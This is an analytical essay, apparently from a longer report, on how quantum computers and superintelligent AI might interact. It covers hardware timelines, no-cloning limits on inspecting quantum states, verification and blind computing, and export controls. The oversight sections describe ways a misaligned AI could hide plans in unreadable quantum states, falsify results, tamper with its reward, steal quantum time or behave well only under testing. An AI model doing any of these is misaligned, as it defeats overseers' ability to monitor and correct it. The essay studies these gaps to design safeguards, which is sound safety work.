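A superintelligence could design a quantum computer in software, but someone would still have to build it. Superconducting qubits need specialised chip fabrication, thousands of control cables and refrigerators that cool to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. The refrigerators use helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from the decay of tritium in nuclear programmes. Trapped ions and neutral atoms need ultra-high vacuum, precise lasers and a lot of optical equipment.

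Each round of testing also takes time. If a design needed 24 rounds of hardware, and each took two months to make, install and measure, the project would last four years. A superintelligence that needed only six rounds would still take a year. Building several versions at once would save time but require more equipment, and suppliers would be more likely to notice the orders.

Sevilla expected quantum hardware to be fairly easy to track because it needs such extreme physical conditions. This is plausible for superconducting machines with hundreds of thousands of qubits, but less convincing for machines that use neutral atoms. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in one array, though they didn't run a computation on them. Caltech and Oratomic estimate that about 26,000 atoms could break 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography in a few days. A machine of that size might fit in a university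 laboratory and use equipment much like that in neighbouring labs.

Some improvements leave no physical trace. Proctor and colleagues changed only the software and the error-correction method on Helios, which raised its error-corrected score from 24 operations to 40 and nearly quadrupled its speed. A superintelligence with remote access to an existing machine could probably do much better. But it could not fit 1,400 logical qubits into Helios's 98 ions, so it would need new hardware for codebreaking or difficult chemistry.

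### Three orders of arrival

If useful quantum computers arrive before superintelligence, a few companies and governments will own them, and most users will rent time over the internet. A superintelligence would have little reason to build its own, because its developer could buy access, or an AI acting without permission could try to steal it. The superintelligence could use the machines immediately, so the gain would be more sudden than if the two arrived in any other order. But people and weaker AI systems would already have used quantum computers for years and published many of the results, so the superintelligence could learn the chemistry they had worked out without running a quantum program.

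**If superintelligence comes first**, the AI, or whoever controls it, decides whether a quantum computer is worth building. More classical chips would help with nearly everything the AI does, while a quantum computer would help with only a few things, so it would probably add chips first. It might still want a quantum computer to simulate materials that its classical methods handle badly, or to decrypt recorded messages. It could also ask a laboratory to make and measure a material, which would often be quicker than building a quantum computer to simulate it.

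**Superintelligence and powerful quantum computers could arrive together**, most likely if AI systems somewhat short of superintelligence do much of the remaining work on quantum hardware. The same organisation might then control both. Google already has leading AI and quantum laboratories, which developed AlphaQubit together. Other AI companies would need a partner or supplier for quantum hardware.

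AI speeds up quantum computing, so an early superintelligence could bring useful quantum computers forward by years, if anyone wanted them. Early quantum computers would hardly change when superintelligence arrives, because quantum computing does little to speed up AI. Once superintelligence exists, useful quantum computers seem unlikely to take several more decades unless classical methods make them pointless.

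### When safety work would be needed

Replacing vulnerable encryption can't wait in any of these cases, because attackers can record messages now and decrypt them once they have a capable quantum computer. The timing of other work, such as monitoring what an AI does with a quantum computer, depends on whether superintelligent AI or capable quantum computers come first.

If quantum computers come first, people have to finish that work before a superintelligence gets access to them. They would have time to practise with weaker AI systems, which would already be using the machines and whose mistakes would be easier to survive.

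If superintelligence comes first, most of the work can wait until someone starts to build a large quantum computer, and a trustworthy AI could do much of it. If the AI is not trustworthy, its developers have a far more urgent problem than quantum hardware. In the meantime, large orders of refrigerators, lasers and control equipment would be worth watching for.

If superintelligent AI and powerful quantum computers arrive together, safety researchers may have no quiet period in which to prepare, so they would need at least a basic plan before either is ready. A sensible time to start planning is when an error-corrected machine first completes more than 10,000 operations. Proctor and colleagues think 20 to 30 logical qubits, made from 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones, could comfortably do this. After that, adding qubits could extend computations very quickly, and the slow progress so far would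 no longer be a useful guide.

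## Whether people could inspect and govern AI that uses quantum hardware

Engineers can pause a classical computer, copy its whole memory and resume the computation unchanged. Many ways of supervising AI depend on this, but nobody can do it to a running quantum computer. How much that matters depends on which parts of an AI run on quantum hardware.

### Why nobody can copy a running quantum state

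Suppose that a machine could copy qubits. It would have to turn a 0 into 00 and a 1 into 11. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so those two cases determine what the machine does to every other qubit. For a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, the result is wrong:

| Outcome | What the machine produces | Two real copies |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
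| 01 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Measuring two real copies would give 01 about 23% of the time, but measuring the machine's output never does, so the machine hasn't copied the state. By the no-cloning theorem, no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. The theorem applies only to unknown states, so anyone who has the program that prepares a state can run it again to make another copy.

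Measuring the state partway through a calculation doesn't work either. In Bernstein and Vazirani's puzzle, all four amplitudes have size ½ after the sealed program has run, and only their signs depend on the rule inside. An inspector who measures at that point gets one of the four outcomes at random whatever the rule is, and so learns nothing about it. The measurement also erases the signs, which makes the final answer random too. Records from error correction wouldn't help, because its constant checks detect errors without revealing the data.

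An inspector could rerun the program many times and reconstruct the quantum state from the results. Sevilla and Moreno note that the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to the number of amplitudes. For 50 qubits that is about 10¹⁵ runs, which would take 36 years at a million runs per second. At the same rate, 100 qubits would take about 40 quadrillion years.

Narrower questions about a quantum state take much less work to answer. The swap test estimates how closely a state matches a reference state, and the number of runs depends on the precision required, not on the number of qubits. An estimate to within 1% takes about 10,000 runs. An inspector who knows what the state should be can therefore check it, but usually needs a quantum computer to prepare the reference state.

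### What an overseer can still see

A quantum program is an ordinary file that lists gates in order. A classical computer sends the instructions to the qubits and records the measurements. An overseer can therefore keep the code that generated the circuit, the circuit, the input data, every measured result, and the time and number of qubits used. Measuring 1,400 qubits at the end of a run returns at most 1,400 bits, about two lines of text.

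Overseers can often tell from a circuit what it is for. A circuit that repeatedly multiplies 2,048-bit numbers and keeps only the remainders strongly suggests factoring. In a chemistry circuit, an expert could probably identify the molecule from the numbers that describe the forces on its electrons. But a superintelligence could write circuits that no person understands, and working out what an arbitrary program does can be extremely hard on any computer. Overseers could ask for a machine-checked proof of what each circuit calculates, like the proofs that Kohli's agents write for their quantum programs.

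Overseers can also test a quantum model without reading its quantum state. Sai and Buyya describe work that applies LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for explaining AI predictions, to trained quantum models. These methods change the inputs and record how the output changes. They can show which parts of an image affected a prediction, but not how the model used them.

### A quantum AI, or a classical AI with a quantum tool

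Sevilla and Moreno left open whether advanced AI would itself run on quantum hardware or would be a classical program that calls quantum subroutines. The classical program is much more likely. Even under generous assumptions about the hardware, a quantum computer would need more than three days to produce one word fragment with an existing language model, and no known method makes up for that slowness. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) finds that AI already helps run quantum devices, while most of the benefits of quantum computing for AI are still prospective.

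A classical AI would use a quantum computer by writing a program, sending it to the machine and reading the result. The reasoning that led it to run the program, and its use of the result, would still take place on classical chips, where people could apply whatever monitoring tools they have.

The quantum memory that Tomašev and colleagues imagine, with fewer than 300 logical qubits, would hold traces of everything a language model had read, but overseers couldn't read them out. They could rebuild the memory only if they had saved all the data that went into it, along with any random measurement results that had affected it. An AI developer that values oversight could use disks instead.

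### Four cases for oversight

Sevilla and Moreno distinguish incentive design (building an agent to pursue good goals) from active oversight (watching an agent and stepping in if it looks unsafe). They argue that quantum computing makes no difference to incentive design, but they found four areas of active oversight where it might.

**Tripwires** raise an alarm or intervene when an agent tries to tamper with its reward, the score it learns to maximise. A tripwire that has to read the agent's internal state could fail on a quantum computer. Sevilla and Moreno suggest building one into the computation instead. An extra qubit starts at 0, and the program flips it to 1 in any part of the superposition that meets a forbidden condition, then freezes that part. If no part meets the condition, the extra qubit stays at 0, and measuring it disturbs nothing. If the forbidden part has a probability of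 one in a million, finding it takes about a million runs with ordinary measurement and on the order of a thousand with amplitude estimation. Someone would still have to define the forbidden condition precisely, which is just as hard on a classical computer.

Sevilla and Moreno add that quantum hardware would give a misaligned agent a good excuse for secrecy. People may get suspicious if an agent starts encrypting its work without needing to, but every useful quantum program has states that nobody can read. They also think an agent might find it easier to hide its plans by classical means.

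**Blinding** hides how an agent's reward is produced, so that the agent can't work out how to cheat. Overseers with a quantum computer could base the reward partly on random samples that a classical agent couldn't efficiently imitate. This seems to add little, because a secret coin toss is just as unpredictable, and an agent can cheat without predicting its reward, for instance by altering the stored score.

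In **informed oversight**, a verifier checks that an agent is behaving safely, without the work growing too much as the agent becomes more capable. A verifier with a quantum computer could do some checks in polynomial time that would take a classical agent exponential time. Sevilla and Moreno also imagine a trusted agent that uses a quantum computer to design and check a stronger successor, which gets no quantum access until it passes. They doubt that people could reliably enforce this. A test of what the successor can do without a quantum computer may also miss what it could do with one, so tests for dangerous abilities should include quantum access if the finished system will have it.

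**Side effects** are unwanted changes that an AI makes to the world. A quantum computation partly collapses its own state when it affects anything outside itself, but overseers can't reliably detect side effects by looking for the collapse, because looking also causes one. In addition, a qubit that is certain to be 0 looks the same whether something outside has measured it or it happens to be 0 in every part of the superposition. A quantum computer doesn't naturally confine an AI either, because a program can send information out if it gives up part of its superposition.

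In 2019 Sevilla and Moreno didn't consider any of this very important, because most of the research they reviewed was incentive design. That reason no longer holds, because developers now read models' written reasoning, study their internal activity and watch what they do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of alignment, since a misaligned AI may behave well to pass. It discusses thoroughly analysing a model's internals as a last step before release, but says current methods are very far from providing the necessary confidence.

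Such an analysis reads intermediate values from a network while it runs, and on a quantum computer those readings would generally disturb the calculation. The four cases would therefore be a serious problem today if AI did its thinking on quantum hardware. Sevilla and Moreno's conclusion still holds because AI does its thinking on classical hardware and there is no good reason to move it. Developers could make it a firm rule to keep an AI's reasoning and memory on classical chips and to use quantum computers only for separate calculations with a recorded question and answer. They would give up almost nothing by following this rule today.

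### Checking a quantum computer's answer

A recorded answer may still be wrong, because of a hardware fault or because an AI that controls the machine has falsified it. Factors are easy to check by multiplying them, but there is usually no such shortcut for checking the energy of a molecule or a material's response to a pulse of light.

In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a classical computer could check any quantum computation. The early methods needed either a checker with a small quantum device or two entangled quantum computers that couldn't communicate. Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, gave the first method for a purely classical checker and a single quantum computer. It works roughly like this:

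1. The checker turns a yes-or-no question into one about energy. If the answer is yes, some state of the qubits has low energy. If it is no, every state has higher energy.
2. The quantum computer prepares a state that supposedly has low energy. To estimate that energy, the checker needs two types of measurement. A standard measurement asks whether a qubit is 0 or 1, while a Hadamard measurement mixes the two amplitudes first, so its result depends on their signs.
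3. For each qubit, the checker sends a scrambling function and keeps a secret key to it. The quantum computer applies the function and sends back the output, which commits it to a particular state.
4. The checker then chooses a round at random. In a test round, the quantum computer has to supply an input that really produces the output it sent. In a Hadamard round, it measures its qubits and reports the results, which the checker decodes with the key.

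The functions come in two kinds that the quantum computer can't tell apart. For a standard measurement, the checker uses the kind whose output already determines whether the qubit is 0 or 1, though only someone with the key can work out which. For a Hadamard measurement, it uses the kind where each output has two possible inputs, one linked to 0 and the other to 1, so the superposition remains.

Suppose those two inputs are 011 and 110, which differ in the first and third places. The quantum computer reports a result of 1 together with a string, say 100. The checker counts the string's 1s in those two places. The count is one, which is odd, so the checker flips the result to 0. The quantum computer can find either input but not both, so it can't predict which of its results the checker will flip, and it can't bias them towards a false answer.

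A cheating machine can pass a single run of the verification test up to three-quarters of the time, according to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019). Its chance of passing 50 runs in a row is below one in a million.

All of this assumes that a quantum computer can't feasibly solve learning with errors, the lattice problem of finding secret numbers from slightly wrong equations. Mahadev uses an unstructured form of the problem, which the quantum algorithm found by Claude does not threaten. But if a superintelligence controlled the quantum computer, it might be able to solve the problem that the checker relies on. The method also takes four messages (*Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, 2026), so the checker has to take part during the computation.

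A checker who can prepare single qubits doesn't need that assumption. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) describes methods that hide tests with known results among the real work, and reports that researchers have run one of them on hardware. Suppose half of all runs are tests, the quantum computer can't tell which, and the checker always detects tampering with a test. A quantum computer that tampers with ten runs then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going undetected.

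These methods certify that an answer is correct, but not that the question was safe to ask. For example, they would confirm the energy of a nerve agent just as they would that of a medicine. They also don't show whether the machine did anything else. They would help most when an AI uses a quantum calculation to persuade people of something, such as that a new material won't explode.

### Hiding the task from the machine's owner

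Lovsted (2026), in *Blind Quantum Computation with a Small Quantum Server*, expects quantum computers to remain scarce for the foreseeable future, so customers will send their work to remote machines whose owners might steal it. Blind quantum computing prevents this. *Verifiable blind observable estimation* (2025) sets out the usual protocol:

1. The customer prepares single qubits, rotates most of them by secret random angles, and sends them to the provider.
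2. The provider entangles them in an agreed pattern.
3. The customer tells the provider at what angle to measure each qubit, and the provider reports the result. In this style of quantum computing, the sequence of angles is the program.
4. The customer corrects each result for the secret settings and uses it to choose later angles.

If the program calls for an angle of 45 degrees and the secret rotation is 90, the customer asks for either 135 or 315 degrees, chosen at random. The extra half turn in 315 swaps the two possible results, so the provider doesn't know whether they were swapped and can't interpret them. Whatever the program, the provider is equally likely to see any of the eight multiples of 45 degrees in a full turn.

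The provider can't copy a qubit to find out its secret angle, and measuring it gives only one bit. *Distributed Quantum Information Processing* (2025) therefore describes the protection as information-theoretic, meaning it doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, so even a superintelligence couldn't get around it by calculation. The provider learns only the class of computation, including the layout of the qubits.

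Real devices may leak more than this. *Blind Quantum Computation on a Modular Superconducting Processor* (2026) describes an experiment with separate customer and provider modules. Researchers examined the qubits at each step of a quantum gate. The provider's module held the intermediate state, but the provider couldn't reconstruct the task from it. The researchers assumed that no stray signals passed between the modules, which current hardware does not strictly guarantee.

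Blind computing hides a customer's circuit from the provider. This would protect a drug company from a dishonest provider, but it would also stop an honest provider from noticing that an AI was using its machine to break codes, because the circuit is the best evidence of what a customer is doing. The provider would still know who was paying and how much computing they used. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud companies can already monitor and limit each customer's use of classical chips, because they bill for it. Providers of blind quantum computing could do the same.

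Blindness also has practical limits. The usual protocol requires the customer to have a device that can send qubits to the provider, whereas an ordinary customer only uploads a file. Purely classical customers can in theory hide their work too, but this adds more overhead and relies on cryptographic assumptions. Lovsted reduces the size of the provider's machine to one qubit for every T gate in the circuit. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes billions of T gates, so doing it blindly would still require billions of qubits unless the provider could reuse them.

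Cloud providers could offer blind computing only to customers whose identity they have checked, and only for jobs too small for codebreaking. For larger jobs, an independent inspector could examine the program in confidence. The inspector would also have to make sure that the customer ran that program.

### When only the overseers have a quantum computer

Most known quantum speedups would give overseers very little advantage over an AI that had no quantum computer, though Sevilla and Moreno hoped that overseers might gain one.

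Overseers might use Grover's algorithm to search for an input that makes a language model misbehave. Each check requires running the model, and at the speeds of Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical machines, the quantum search would overtake a single classical chip only after roughly 500 million years. Shor's algorithm would let overseers read messages that an AI had encrypted with RSA, but a superintelligence trying to keep its messages secret would be unlikely to use RSA.

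Chemistry is more promising. If an AI proposed a new catalyst and described how it worked, overseers could check some of the claims with their own quantum simulations, without relying on the AI's surrogate models. They could also use the paired measurements described earlier to test a quantum device the AI had built.

These checks help verify an AI's scientific work, but they reveal little about its goals. The advantage could also disappear if an AI with internet access rented or stole time on somebody else's quantum computer. Overseers would usually get more from extra classical chips, which can run monitoring programs and other AI systems.

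### What current rules measure

Many proposed AI rules count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are ordinary arithmetic steps such as multiplications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

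Hoefler and colleagues' quantum computer would take about 30 billion years to perform 10²² multiplications. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, less than a trillionth as many operations. Counting arithmetic operations therefore remains a reasonable way to limit AI training, which will stay on classical chips, but it misses nearly everything a quantum computer does well. Scher and colleagues warn that new ways of developing AI could make their treaty less effective.

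US rules on renting computing power have a similar gap. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from certain countries, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score for classical chips, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s. The official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) doesn't mention quantum computers.

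Separate controls apply to exports of quantum computers themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) combines the number of physical qubits with the error rate of the C-NOT, a common two-qubit gate, because larger machines can tolerate more errors. Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an unofficial copy of the list, gives these thresholds:

| Connected, controllable qubits | Controls apply if the error rate is at most |
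|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 199 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200 to 349 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 350 to 499 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 500 to 699 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

Other countries have adopted similar limits. The PC Gamer article *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* argues that existing machines are too basic to be worth restricting. That is fair for the smallest machines in the table, since a 34-qubit state has about 17 billion amplitudes, which fit in the memory of one large server. But every machine in the estimates for FeMoco and for breaking RSA or elliptic curves has well over 2,000 physical qubits, so the controls would cover all of them.

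Governments can also restrict exports of the parts used in quantum computers. Some materials and equipment have few suppliers, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026). But RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that export controls have sped up China's efforts to make its own refrigerators and other components. The United States also relies on Chinese suppliers, according to CNAS's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026). Freymann argues in *The Quantum Revolution* (2026) that no single country can control the whole supply chain. Export controls may therefore delay a rival without stopping it.

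Export controls also do little about cloud access. Since 2009 the US government has generally held that renting out computing power is not an export. IonQ (2025), which makes trapped-ion quantum computers, relies on this view for its cloud service and says that two of its machines generally need no export licence either. IBM has blocked Chinese internet addresses from its quantum cloud, according to Lawfare, but an internet address is weak evidence of a user's location.

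In January 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which could close this gap. It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to items under its export rules when their use could seriously threaten national security. The bill doesn't name quantum computers, but they are already on the control list. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Senate was considering the bill and supports rules that would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

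Even if the bill became law, it would apply to foreign users, so an American company's AI could still use an American quantum computer without triggering any of these export rules. For AI safety, though, the user's nationality is hardly the main concern.

### What a sensible rule would measure

A better rule would be based on the largest computation a machine can complete reliably, measured in logical qubits and logical operations. Estimates in physical qubits go out of date faster. The estimate for breaking RSA fell 200-fold in physical qubits, while Gidney's 2025 method cut the number of logical qubits only about fourfold. Governments could require owners to register any machine that can run a million operations on 100 logical qubits, which is far less than breaking RSA or calculating FeMoco's energy would take. The register would be cheap to keep at first, because few companies could build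 such a machine. Regulators would need to review the threshold often, since AI keeps finding shorter programs.

The rule should also account for speed, because a machine that breaks a key in minutes is far more dangerous than one that needs a month. Providers could report how many logical operations each customer uses, and regulators could add up the totals across providers.

Limits on the length of each job would be easier to enforce on quantum computers because quantum states cannot be copied. Someone training an AI on classical chips can stay under a limit more easily by saving the work and continuing in another data centre, whereas a quantum computation cannot be saved this way. Some versions of Shor's algorithm replace one long run with several shorter ones, but for years to come each of these would still be far longer than most ordinary jobs need to be. A provider could therefore block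 codebreaking by limiting the length of runs for unverified customers, without having to understand every circuit.

Developers should log every call an AI makes to a quantum computer, including the circuit, input, output and the AI's stated reason. They should store the log where the AI can't change it. A person should have to approve very long runs and blind computations. These measures wouldn't catch a dangerous calculation that looked like ordinary chemistry, so people would still have to watch what the AI did with the result, especially if it tried to order materials or have something made.
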